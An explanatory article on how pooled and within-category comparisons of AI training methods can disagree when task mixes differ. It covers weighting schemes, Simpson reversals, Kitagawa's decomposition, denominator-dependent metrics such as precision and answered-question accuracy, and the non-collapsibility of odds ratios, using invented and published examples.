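# Pooled and within-category comparisons of training methods when the task mix changes

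## What is being compared when two training methods are averaged over tasks?

A training method is a procedure for producing an AI model or changing how an existing one behaves. To choose between two methods, developers usually train a model with each, test both models on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them) and see which scores higher. Most benchmarks contain several kinds of task, so developers can compare average scores over all the tasks (the pooled comparison) or compare scores within each kind (the within-category comparison). The two comparisons can favour different methods, and the disagreement matters most when the model's users bring a different mix of tasks from the one in the benchmark.

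### Methods, categories and estimands

Two training methods can differ in their data, their objective or how the optimizer updates the model. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compares versions of a multilingual text collection by training on each, so its methods differ only in how the text was put together. Training also involves chance. A random seed sets things such as the order of the training examples, so the same method produces a different model with each new seed. Because different seeds may lead to different solutions, *Measured or Real?* (2026) treats the mean over seeds as the quantity to measure. Few teams can do many runs, and *skLEP* (2025), a benchmark for understanding Slovak, reports means over three seeds. From here on, a method's score means its average over runs.

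A category is a kind of task, such as chat or coding, that the evaluator fixes before seeing any results. An evaluator who chose the categories afterwards could choose them to favour one method. There is rarely one obvious way to divide tasks into categories. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection that sorts test items by subject, by skill and by whether they depend on a particular culture. Model rankings vary substantially across its categories, and two models within 5 percentage points of each other in overall accuracy can have quite different strengths.

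The quantity that a comparison is meant to estimate is its estimand. The term comes from statistics and is used most in clinical trials. Training material from ICH, the international body that harmonises the rules for drug trials, describes it as "what is to be estimated" and ties it to the clinical question behind the trial. The question comes first, then the estimand, then the data and the formula. ICH's definition also requires that the estimand describe outcomes in the same patients under each treatment. For training methods, tasks take the place of patients, so the estimand should describe outcomes on the same tasks under method A and method B.

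Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applies the idea to public rankings of AI agents. One of his cases is a pair of entries on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, that solved 396 and 394 of 500 tasks (success rates of 0.792 and 0.788). The ranking shows which entry solved more of those 500 tasks. Counting every software repository in the benchmark equally gives a different estimand, which the evaluator has to compute separately from the same records.

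*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) draws a related distinction between a model's average value if a whole target population used it and its value in a given context. Someone choosing one model for everybody needs the population average, but recommending a model for a particular job requires knowing its value in that context.

### The formula

Write aₖ for method A's mean score in category k, and bₖ for method B's. The within-category effect is

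dₖ = aₖ − bₖ,

which is positive where A is better. Write qₖ for the share of tasks that falls in category k. The shares sum to one, and together they make up the task mix q. The target-weighted comparison is then

D(q) = Σ qₖdₖ,

where the sum runs over all categories. A wins if D(q) is positive and B wins if it is negative. Both methods need results in every category that has a positive share.

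Averaging each method's results first and then subtracting gives the same number, because Σ qₖaₖ − Σ qₖbₖ = Σ qₖ(aₖ − bₖ). Both averages must use the same q. Statisticians call this standardization, and Huang uses it as his primary estimate. A raw pooled comparison subtracts one method's overall average from the other's, and each average covers whatever tasks that method was tested on, so the mixes may differ. When both methods are tested on the whole of one benchmark, the raw comparison equals D(q) with the benchmark's own mix as q.

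The following invented scores for two methods illustrate the formula. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better. The score for "hazardous requests" measures how well the model handles requests that could help someone do serious harm.

| Category | Method A | Method B | Effect dₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84 | 80 | +4 |
| Coding | 57 | 60 | −3 |
| Hazardous requests | 88 | 94 | −6 |

If 60 per cent of the benchmark is chat, 35 per cent coding and 5 per cent hazardous requests, then D(q) = 0.60 × 4 − 0.35 × 3 − 0.05 × 6 = 2.40 − 1.05 − 0.30 = 1.05, so A leads. Two other sets of weights reverse the result.

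| Weights (chat / coding / hazardous) | A's average | B's average | D(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark mix, 60 / 35 / 5 | 74.75 | 73.70 | +1.05 |
| Equal categories, ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 76.33 | 78.00 | −1.67 |
| Deployment mix, 30 / 65 / 5 | 66.65 | 67.70 | −1.05 |

Nobody retrained or retested anything between the rows. The six scores in the first table are fixed, and so are the three effects.

In this example of mix dependence, the winner changes with the task mix because A is better at chat and B is better at the other two categories. In a Simpson reversal, by contrast, one method wins in every category but loses the pooled comparison. *Simpson's Paradox* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) shows that this can happen only if the two methods are evaluated on different task mixes.

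With one shared mix, D(q) lies between the smallest effect and the largest, here −6 and +4, and each value in that range is produced by some mix. If hazardous requests stay at 5 per cent and chat has share c, coding has the remaining 0.95 − c. Then D(q) = 4c − 3(0.95 − c) − 0.30 = 7c − 3.15, which is zero at c = 0.45. A therefore leads when chat makes up more than 45 per cent of the work, and B leads when it makes up less.

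Two methods can also differ little overall but a lot within categories. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* defines a "profile gap" as the mean absolute difference between two models across categories. For the invented methods, the profile gap is (4 + 3 + 6)/3, or 4.33 points, about four times A's lead on the benchmark mix.

### Every average has weights

A plain average over test items implicitly weights each category by its share of the items. If category k holds nₖ of the benchmark's N items, the plain average difference is Σ (nₖ/N)dₖ, which is D(q) with qₖ = nₖ/N. These shares may reflect a considered view about which tasks matter, or just which test items were easy to collect.

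The equal-category average, also called the macro-average, sets every qₖ to 1/K, where K is the number of categories. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* scores its text recipes by taking the mean within each category and then averaging those means. The stated reason is to stop categories with more benchmarks from dominating the total. That is a reasonable aim, but it gives more weight to each item in a small category. In the invented example, the benchmark has twelve chat items for every hazardous request, so each hazardous request counts twelve times as much as each chat item. An evaluator can also change the result without changing any scores by splitting "coding" into two categories.

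How much this matters depends on the benchmark. *GENEB* (2026), which tests models of genetic sequences, has 100 tasks in 13 categories, and 30 of those tasks concern histone modifications (chemical changes to the proteins that package DNA). That category gets 30 per cent of the total weight if all tasks count equally, but 7.7 per cent if all categories do. Yet the 40 models rank in nearly the same order either way, with a rank correlation of 0.988. This is good evidence that the ordering as a whole is stable, but weaker evidence about any two neighbouring models, because a few neighbours can swap places and barely change the correlation. The caveat matters when comparing training methods, since rival methods often produce models that rank close together.

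Some weighting schemes fall between these two. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates how long a software task an AI can complete half the time, using 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, follow METR in reducing the influence of large families with square-root weights, so that a family four times as large counts twice as much. On the invented benchmark, square-root weights are about 48.7, 37.2 and 14.1 per cent, and B leads by 0.01 points, which is a tie for any practical purpose. Square-root weights have their own q, and falling between the other two schemes doesn't make them the right choice. Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, so changing that distribution changes the quantity being estimated.

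Commercial rankings involve the same choice. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and a general category equal weights of 25 per cent in a single headline index. In version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis announced in September 2026, agents and general tasks had weights of 30 per cent each, and coding and scientific reasoning had 20 per cent each. The categories changed as well as the weights, so the versions are not directly comparable.

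Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, reports category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 for Mistral Large 4, which give an overall score of 26.0 under equal weights. For a customer whose work was 70 per cent coding, where the model scored 18.9, and 10 per cent each of the other categories, the overall score would be about 21.8. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* partly addresses such differences with separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own weights.

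The scale used to score each category also affects its weight in the average. Any D(q) treats a point in one category as worth a point in another, which seems wrong in an example from *skLEP*. Scores on its grammatical task should exceed 95, while scores on question answering are around 75, so one extra point removes a fifth of the remaining error in the first and only a few per cent in the second. *skLEP* therefore reports relative error reduction alongside the plain average. In the invented example, B's 6 points on hazardous requests halve the shortfall from a perfect score, from 12 to 6, while A's 4 points on chat cut it by a fifth, from 20 to 16. Doubling the scale of one category's scores has the same effect on the sum as doubling its weight, so an evaluator has to state how points in different categories are valued as well as the task mix.

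### Equal weights and actual use

The third row of the invented table uses weights from deployment. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) examines how far an equal-weight score can differ from what users encounter. "Jagged intelligence" is AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase for a model doing one task well and failing at another that looks much like it. The paper is economic theory and contains no data. Gans represents tasks as points along a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its expected error is small near a known point and largest in the middle of a long gap.

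A benchmark with one item per gap gives every gap the same weight, but users' tasks do not. If those tasks are spread evenly along the line, the number in each gap is proportional to the gap's length.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge made of two repeating spans, one of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20 per cent of the way on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones, so the average span, weighted by distance walked, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Both figures are weighted averages of 2 and 8, the first with weights of 50/50 and the second 20/80.

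In general, the user's average is 1 + CV² times the equal-weight average, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5 and the factor is 1.36. If the known points fall at random (a Poisson process), CV is 1 and the factor is 2. Expected squared error within a gap is proportional to the gap's length, so in that case users get twice the benchmark's expected squared error.

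Gans prefers to correct the benchmark by keeping each category's score and replacing the benchmark's weights with shares from usage logs or other records of what people ask. This is standardization again, applied to one model at a time. He applies it to suites such as GLUE, an early set of language-understanding tests whose headline score is roughly an equal average over tasks. He calls this equal weighting "task-uniform" aggregation, and it is an equal-category average when each task is its own category.

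The factor of two is less trustworthy than the correction because it depends on the AI being weakest in the largest regions of use. That holds by construction on Gans's line, where the known points fall without regard to where users are. But developers have good reason to gather training data for the tasks customers bring most. Where they succeed, the model is strongest in the busiest categories, and equal weights make it look worse than its users find it. Gans acknowledges this condition in his appendix. He proposes a wide spread of error rates across categories as a warning sign of a misleading average, but the sign is informative only if larger categories also have more errors. Only usage data for a given product can show whether equal weights overstate or understate the errors its users see.

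Gans's result also concerns one model's score, whereas a choice between methods depends on the difference between two scores. In the invented example, moving from the benchmark mix to the deployment mix lowers both averages because coding is the hardest category for both methods. B's average falls 6.00 points, from 73.70 to 67.70. A would have kept its lead if its average had fallen by the same amount, but it falls 8.10 points, from 74.75 to 66.65. The extra 2.10 points account for the entire change in D(q) from +1.05 to −1.05.

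## How can a method win in every category and lose overall?

The averages in the tables above all use the same category weights for both methods. Averages taken from usage records rarely do, and a Simpson reversal is possible when the weights differ between the methods.

### Why one shared mix rules it out

Suppose A is better in every category, so that every dₖ is positive, and call the smallest of these effects m. No share is negative, so putting m in place of each dₖ can only lower the weighted sum or leave it unchanged:

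D(q) = Σ qₖdₖ ≥ Σ qₖm = m Σ qₖ = m > 0.

The last equality holds because the shares sum to one. A therefore leads overall by at least its smallest lead in any category, regardless of the task mix, the number of categories or their difficulty. This requires the overall score to be a mean over tasks, which some common metrics are not.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work in business software, ran 16 systems on the same 555 tasks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest success rate on easy, medium and hard tasks (88.4, 81.7 and 79.7 per cent). Because every system ran the same tasks, it also had to come first overall, with 464 solved. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 81.26 per cent. On the hard tasks, Sonnet 5 came second and Sol came ninth, seven tasks behind, so Sol must have made up those seven on the easier ones. A benchmark with more hard tasks would have put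 Sonnet 5 ahead, so a ranking can depend on the task mix even when every system gets the same mix.

### When each method has its own mix

Now let the mixes differ. Write uₖ for the share of A's records in category k and vₖ for the share of B's. The raw pooled comparison is

R = Σ uₖaₖ − Σ vₖbₖ.

The proof above fails here because aₖ and bₖ no longer have the same weight, so R is not an average of the effects dₖ.

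A second invented example, separate from the one with chat, coding and hazardous requests, has only two categories, routine and hard tasks. A succeeds on 90 per cent of routine tasks and 40 per cent of hard ones, while B succeeds on 85 per cent and 30 per cent. Routine tasks make up 20 per cent of A's records and 80 per cent of B's. With 1,000 records each, the counts are as follows.

| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
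|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 180 of 200 (90%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Method B | 680 of 800 (85%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |

A beats B by 5 points on routine tasks and by 10 on hard ones, but trails by 24 points overall. A's average is based mostly on hard tasks and B's mostly on routine ones, so the overall gap is mostly the difference between A's 40 per cent on hard tasks and B's 85 per cent on routine ones.

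A leads when both methods are scored on the same mix, as the proof implies. On B's mix, A would average 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 per cent, which beats B's 74. On A's mix, B would average 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 30 = 41 per cent, which is below A's 50.

### Splitting the raw difference

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide a difference between two averages into a part that comes from the scores and a part that comes from the mixes. In the notation used here,

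R = Σ (aₖ − bₖ)(uₖ + vₖ)/2 + Σ (uₖ − vₖ)(aₖ + bₖ)/2.

The first sum is the within-category part, which weights each effect by the average of the two methods' shares. The second is the mix part, which multiplies each difference in shares by the average of the two methods' scores. Multiplying out the brackets for one category cancels the cross terms and leaves uₖaₖ − vₖbₖ, so the two parts add up to exactly R.

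| | Routine | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-category part | 5 × 0.5 = +2.5 | 10 × 0.5 = +5.0 | +7.5 |
| Mix part | −0.6 × 87.5 = −52.5 | +0.6 × 35 = +21.0 | −31.5 |
| Raw difference | | | −24.0 |

Only the total of the mix part is meaningful. Adding 10 points to all four scores would change its two entries to −58.5 and +27.0, but their sum would still be −31.5.

Economists use the same formula to separate changes in who works where from changes in pay. *Decomposing Wage Stagnation* (2026) splits a change in average log wages into the part due to the demographic composition of workers and the part due to wages within each type of worker. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) relies mainly on a three-part version, which uses one group as the baseline and reports an interaction term separately. With B as the baseline, the invented case gives +6 for the scores,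 −33 for the mix and +3 for the interaction. The interaction is positive because A has a larger share of its records than B does in the category where A's lead is larger. Kitagawa's formula splits the interaction equally between the scores and the mix.

The within-category part could thus be +6 (B's mix), +9 (A's mix) or +7.5 (the midpoint). When one method wins in every category, this choice can't change which method comes out ahead, since all three numbers are averages of positive effects. It matters much more when the methods win in different categories. Suppose that in the three-category example A's records have the benchmark mix of 60/35/5 and B's have the deployment mix of 30/65/5. A averages 74.75 and B 67.70, a raw lead of 7.05 for A. The within-category part is +1.05 on A's mix and −1.05 on B's. At the midpoint it is exactly zero, so the mix accounts for all 7.05 points. Kitagawa's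 formula, which uses the midpoint, explains a raw difference well enough, but the midpoint of two accidental mixes is not the task mix of any actual deployment.

### How unequal the mixes have to be

If A wins in every category, the within-category part is positive, so B leads the pooled comparison exactly when the mix part is negative and larger in absolute value.

With two categories, the mix part is the difference in routine shares times the gap between the categories' average scores. The two methods average 87.5 on routine tasks and 35 on hard tasks, a gap of 52.5 points, so the mix part is −0.6 × 52.5 = −31.5 points. B leads when its routine share exceeds A's by more than the within-category part divided by this gap. If the two routine shares always add up to 100 per cent, as they do here, the within-category part stays at 7.5 points and the threshold is 7.5/52.5, or about 14.3 percentage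 points. For example, with routine shares of 42 per cent for A and 58 per cent for B, B leads by 61.9 to 61.0.

Training methods often differ by less than these two. If A leads by 2 points in each of two categories and scores in the categories are 50 points apart, A's overall lead disappears when its share of tasks from the harder category is 4 percentage points higher than B's. Two sets of usage records could easily differ by that much in a month.

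The scores must also meet a necessary condition from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For training methods, this means A's lowest category score must be below B's highest. Otherwise, no pair of mixes can put B ahead. When the condition holds, B comes out ahead if A's mix is almost entirely its worst category and B's is almost entirely its best. In the invented case, the two scores are 40 and 85, so the condition is easily met.

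An analyst can also check whether the raw gap is too large for the task mix to explain. Shares can't differ by more than 100 points, so with two categories the mix part can't be larger than the difficulty gap. If the categories were only 10 points apart, A could not have won both while B led by 24 points overall. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (Vellaisamy, 2014) describes a closely related rule from Jerome Cornfield and colleagues (1959), which compares the observed difference with the effect of the suspected third factor.

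In simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia, the chance of a reversal in a randomly generated table was at most 3 per cent. That figure is a poor guide to AI usage records, where task mixes often differ for systematic reasons.

### From Westergaard to Blyth

Statisticians corrected for this problem long before it had a name. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces the correction to the actuary F. Neison. In January 1844, he objected to comparing districts by average age at death, because no two districts had the same age distribution. He recalculated each district's figure as if its population had the same age distribution as London's.

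In 1882 the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard showed how much a comparison could depend on the categories used. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 of the Danish doctors he studied died. National death rates for men of the same ages implied only 301 deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But the doctors lived disproportionately in towns, where death rates were higher. Using separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside raised the expected number to 392, which made medicine look fairly healthy. The reversal was only partial, because rural doctors did die more often than their neighbours (74 deaths against an expected 53).

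Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903 described associations that appear or vanish when an analyst combines groups, and Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel set a reversal as an exercise in their 1934 logic textbook. Simpson's paradox takes its name from Edward Simpson's 1951 paper, which includes an example where a treatment's benefit disappears in the combined figures but does not reverse. The treatment helps men (8 of 13 recover with it, 4 of 7 without it) and women (12 of 27 with it, 2 of 5 without it), but when men and women are combined, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover.

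Colin Blyth named the paradox after Simpson in 1972 and, according to Vellaisamy, traced it to the unequal weights. Vellaisamy gives a small version of the best-known case, graduate admissions at Berkeley. Women are admitted at a higher rate than men in both history (2 of 8 women, 1 of 5 men) and geography (4 of 5 women, 6 of 8 men). Yet overall, only 6 of 13 women are admitted, compared with 7 of 13 men, because more women than men applied to history, which admitted a smaller share of its applicants.

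Many authors now use "Simpson's paradox" for any case in which an average conceals something. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), which examines whether training a language model to be fairer on one attribute makes it less fair on others, applies the term to its finding of no such harm in the aggregate but significant harm in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. But gains in some contexts can cancel losses in others under a single shared mix, so this pattern requires neither unequal mixes nor a win in every category. Giving both methods the same mix prevents a true reversal, but the average can still hide losses in some categories.

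### Where unequal mixes come from

A benchmark that runs every method on every task gives all the methods the same task mix, but in records of real use each method has its own. If a company offers one model in a consumer app and another in a tool for engineers, the two logs contain different kinds of work from the first day.

Routers make the imbalance systematic. A router is a program that assigns each request to a model, and developers often set it to save the stronger, more expensive model for harder requests. The stronger model then handles mostly hard tasks, as A did in the invented case, and its raw success rate will look worse as the router gets better at spotting hard requests.

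Users who pick their own model can have the same effect, without either model's developer deciding on the task mix. They may turn to the model they trust most after another model has failed at a task, or use a familiar model for all their simple tasks.

Missing runs can unbalance even a fixed benchmark. Huang found that in AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs with expert ratings, the Llama agent has no runs on one of the four task groups. In tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, 34 of the 44 public submissions cover the retail tasks and only 18 cover banking. Averaging over whatever each submission attempted would compare submissions on different sets of tasks. When Huang restricted AgentRewardBench to the three groups that all the agents had attempted and weighted them equally, the scores fell by up to 5.1 points but the ranking stayed the same. In *CogArena* (2026), which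 puts AI agents through behavioural experiments, the number of usable sessions also differs sharply between models, so the paper does not rank them on per-task means alone.

Failures can also determine which runs an evaluator scores. *AgentLens* (2026) grades the quality of software agents' successful runs. A weaker agent has fewer successes, and they might come mostly from easy tasks, which could inflate its score. A check on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once produced the same ranking, probably because task difficulty had no correlation with quality among the successful runs (r = 0.00). Those tasks don't cover the full range of difficulty, so the check supports the ranking only for the difficulties they include. Here each model's ability also affects its task mix, which isn't necessarily true of routed traffic.

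### Coding agents on GitHub

Some of the best public records of AI systems at work come from coding agents. These agents write software and submit it as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. The AIDev dataset collects these pull requests from GitHub, and several teams have compared the agents' merge rates.

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, studied 7,156 pull requests by type of task. The agents had quite different mixes of tasks. Bug fixes made up 41.6 per cent of GitHub Copilot's pull requests, while new features made up 52.5 per cent of Claude Code's. Success rates also varied by type, from 82.1 per cent for documentation to 66.1 per cent for new features. OpenAI Codex had a higher overall success rate than Devin, at 77.9 per cent to 61.6, and was far ahead on bug fixes, at 83.0 to 45.6. Devin led on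 tests, at 64.7 to 59.6, but a full reversal would require it to lead in every category.

Even Devin's lead on tests depends on which pull requests are included. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) used a much larger part of the same dataset, with 33,549 pull requests, and Codex leads on tests by 84 to 50 per cent. Pinna and colleagues had kept only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. That is a reasonable way to find work that people examined, but it probably left an unusual subset of Codex's work, since Rahman and colleagues report that 98.2 per cent of Codex's pull requests have no review comments.

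No pair of agents in Rahman and colleagues' figures shows a full reversal, but applying Kitagawa's formula to their counts and rates shows that even a large difference in mix may explain little of a gap. Codex's overall merge rate is 39.8 points higher than Copilot's. Bug fixes are 40 per cent of Copilot's work and 20 per cent of Codex's, yet the difference in mix accounts for only about −0.1 points of that lead. This is because each agent's merge rate is nearly the same for bug fixes as for new features (82 and 81 per cent for Codex, 42 and 38 for Copilot), so replacing one with the other barely changes the average. The difference in mix accounts for about 1.4 points of Devin's 10.6-point lead over Copilot.

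The same data do show a near-complete reversal when the comparison is between ways of working, with the agents as the categories. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests with and without a "Co-Authored-By" line, which they take as a sign of human involvement. Of those with the line, 53.8 per cent were merged, against 79.8 per cent of those without it, a difference of −26.0 points.

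| Agent | Share with the line | Merge rate with | Merge rate without | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% | −4.4 |
| Copilot | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% | +41.2 |
| Cursor | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% | +3.7 |
| Devin | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% | +33.5 |
| Claude Code | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% | +5.1 |

Codex has a high merge rate and rarely adds the line, so it supplies about 94 per cent of the pull requests without it. Copilot and Devin have much lower merge rates and supply most of the pull requests with it. Kitagawa's formula gives a within-category part of about +14.6 points and a mix part of about −40.6. Yu and colleagues call this a textbook Simpson's paradox. A strict Simpson's paradox would need a positive difference in every category, and Codex's is negative, although its confidence interval includes zero.

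Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, repeated the comparison on 71,677 pull requests from six agents. The pooled difference was −21.8 points, but +23.7 without Codex. Only four of the six agents had positive differences this time, and Cursor's fell from +3.7 to −10.6. They call the result "Simpson-type", which is the better description. The two parts of the pooled difference are about +15.2 and −37.1 points, close to the earlier split.

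The positive within-agent differences are not good evidence that human co-authors help, either. In the smaller dataset, more than half of Copilot's pull requests without the line were labelled as unfinished drafts, which maintainers had little reason to merge. When the first team compared pull requests by the same agent in the same repository, the difference for Devin fell from 33.5 points to 1.6. The difference for Copilot was still 36.2 points, but it was only 4.8 among pull requests with more than one commit (a saved set of changes). Only 38 of those lacked the line, too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the same comparison in the larger dataset gave −1.1 points. The difference within each agent was still a raw pooled comparison, because the mix of repositories and of drafts and finished work differed between pull requests with and without the line.

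## Which metrics can reverse even when both methods face the same test items?

Testing both methods on the same items rules out a Simpson reversal when the overall score is a mean over those items. The mean adds up the item scores and divides by the number of items, which neither method can change. Some widely used metrics are calculated differently. Precision divides by the number of items the method itself flagged, and AUROC compares pairs of items that can come from different categories. With either metric, a method can win in every category and still lose overall on identical test items. Pooling categories can also change an odds ratio in unexpected ways, but it can't turn a win in every category into an overall loss.

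### When the method chooses its own denominator

Precision is the share of a method's flags that are correct. Suppose two methods look for fraud in the same 200 messages, 100 emails and 100 texts.

| | Emails: correct flags | Texts: correct flags | All correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 9 of 10 (90%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Method B | 72 of 90 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

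A has higher precision than B on both emails and texts, but B's overall precision is 30 points higher. Although both methods read the same messages, 90 per cent of A's flags are on texts, where precision is low, and 90 per cent of B's are on emails. Kitagawa's formula splits the overall difference (A minus B) into a within-category part of +10 points and a mix part of −40.

The precision figures aren't a fair comparison within each category, either. A flagged ten emails and B flagged 90, so A may have picked out only the most obvious cases. Suppose 80 of the emails and 40 of the texts are fraudulent. Then A found 9 of the 80 fraudulent emails and B found 72, while A found 36 of the 40 fraudulent texts and B found 3. Recall, the share of true cases that a method finds, can't produce a Simpson reversal on a shared test set, because its denominator, the number of fraudulent messages, is the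 same for both methods. Overall, B found 75 of the 120 fraudulent messages and A found 45. A's higher precision in both categories is therefore a poor reason to choose it for a company whose fraud arrives mostly by email.

Accuracy on attempted questions has the same weakness. Some tests let a model decline to answer, and researchers often report the share of answered questions that it got right, which *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) calls "Reliable Accuracy". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives results for several older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4o answered 38.2 per cent of all questions correctly and declined 1.0 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 per cent correctly and declined 35.0 per cent. GPT-4o leads by 9.3 points on all questions, but Claude leads by 5.9 points on the questions each model attempted, with 44.5 per cent correct against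 38.6 per cent.

Newer models differ even more in how often they decline. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test of Arctic science, OpenAI's Astra was right on 54.0 per cent of the questions it answered and GPT-5.6 Sol on 29.1 per cent. But Astra declined 68.6 per cent of the questions and Sol only 1.1 per cent. About half of the questions have no correct option, so a model that answers everything can't score much above 50 per cent on this measure. Astra also declined 63.0 per cent of the questions that did have a correct option. Astra's lead reflects some mixture of better knowledge and greater caution, which accuracy on answered questions can't separate.

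Training can change how many questions a model answers, and therefore the denominator of its accuracy on answered questions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models with different penalties for wrong answers and counts the questions that each model declines at least half the time. Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 increased the number from 154 to 321 on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics, and from 2,312 to 5,187 on two sets of medical questions. A model trained without a penalty was right on 88.5 per cent of the maths problems but about half of the medical questions. The higher penalty removed far more questions from the harder medical sets, which alone could raise pooled accuracy on the remaining questions.

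Much of this declining was sensible, since the unpenalised model solved only 33.6 per cent of the maths problems that the model with a penalty of 1 declined. But it solved 75.2 per cent of those declined at a penalty of 10, so the extra caution also prevented many correct answers.

An evaluator can prevent such reversals on a shared test set by scoring every question, including those a model declines. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives one point for a correct answer, zero for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. The score is the mean over all questions, so a method that scores higher in every category must also score higher overall. With λ = 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores −7.2 points per 100 questions and GPT-4o scores −22.6. Claude leads whenever λ is above about 0.38. The evaluator still has to decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers, but the penalty is explicit and the same for every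 model.

### Simpson's bias in training objectives

Ratios of totals cause a related problem during training. In *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call the gap between a metric calculated once for a whole dataset and the average of the same metric over single examples "Simpson's bias". Many metrics for language tasks have the form ΣAᵢ/ΣBᵢ, where i runs over examples. Averaging the ratios Aᵢ/Bᵢ gives the same number if Bᵢ is constant or if every ratio is equal. Accuracy meets the first condition because Bᵢ is always 1, but precision generally meets neither.

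The difference matters because training usually updates a model from a few examples at a time. Developers may want a high Dice score (F1), which is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of the number of flags and the number of true cases. They prefer it to accuracy when true cases are rare, because a model that never flags anything can then be highly accurate. One simple approach is to calculate Dice for each example and train on the average, adding a small constant γ to the top and bottom of the fraction to avoid dividing by zero.

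But the average then contains no more information than accuracy. If the model correctly flags an example, its score is (2 + γ)/(2 + γ) = 1. If it correctly leaves an example alone, the score is γ/γ = 1. Either kind of mistake gives γ/(1 + γ). With an error rate of e, the average is therefore

1 − e/(1 + γ),

which rises exactly when accuracy rises, whatever the positive value of γ. Averaging over single examples removes the very feature for which developers chose the metric.

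Yuan and colleagues found the same kind of gap for macro-F1, which averages Dice over several classes, and for BLEU, a translation metric that counts matching word sequences across a whole set of texts. During training, the two versions of a metric moved in different directions in 59 of 115 steps on one paraphrase dataset, 46 of 100 on another and 77 of 195 in translation. These counts are fairly weak evidence, because a model changes little in one step and small changes easily differ in sign.

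The final scores are more informative. Models trained with a Dice loss had lower F1 than models trained with ordinary cross-entropy on all three tasks: 89.00 against 89.78 and 87.39 against 87.84 on the paraphrase datasets, and 82.61 against 86.14 on recognising names in text. That fits the derivation, but cross-entropy isn't designed to optimise F1 either, so we can't tell from this comparison how much a true F1 objective would have improved the scores.

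Simpson's bias concerns two ways of scoring one model, so it differs from a Simpson reversal. A metric can have the bias without allowing a reversal between categories. For example, averaging recall over single examples distorts it, but recall can't reverse because its denominator is the same for both methods.

### Odds ratios and collapsibility

Researchers often compare success rates with logistic regression, which reports odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio is A's odds divided by B's. Suppose A solves 90 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones, while B solves 80 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones.

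| | A | B | Difference | Ratio of scores | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90% | 80% | +10 points | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| Hard tasks | 20% | 10% | +10 points | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Even mix | 55% | 45% | +10 points | 1.22 | 1.49 |

The odds ratio is 2.25 for easy tasks and 2.25 for hard ones, but only 1.49 for an even mix. Both methods faced the same tasks in the same proportions, so unequal mixes can't explain the drop. The pooled ratio is lower because a 10-point gap near 0% or 100% multiplies the odds by more than a 10-point gap near 50%, and pooling moves both methods' averages toward 50%.

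Because of this, statisticians say the odds ratio is not collapsible. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure as collapsible if its value for a whole population is always a weighted average of its values in the subgroups, with positive weights that sum to one. These weights may depend on the subgroups' sizes and on their outcomes without treatment. If the weights are the subgroups' shares of the population, the measure is directly collapsible.

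The difference between two mean scores is directly collapsible, meaning that the pooled difference is the average of the category differences, weighted by the task mix. This is why D(q) works. The ratio of scores is also collapsible, but its weights are each category's share of B's successes. In the table, eight-ninths of B's successes come from easy tasks, so the pooled ratio is 8/9 × 1.125 + 1/9 × 2.00 = 1.22. The odds ratio is not collapsible, since it is 2.25 in both categories but 1.49 when pooled, and no weighted average of 2.25 and 2.25 can equal 1.49.

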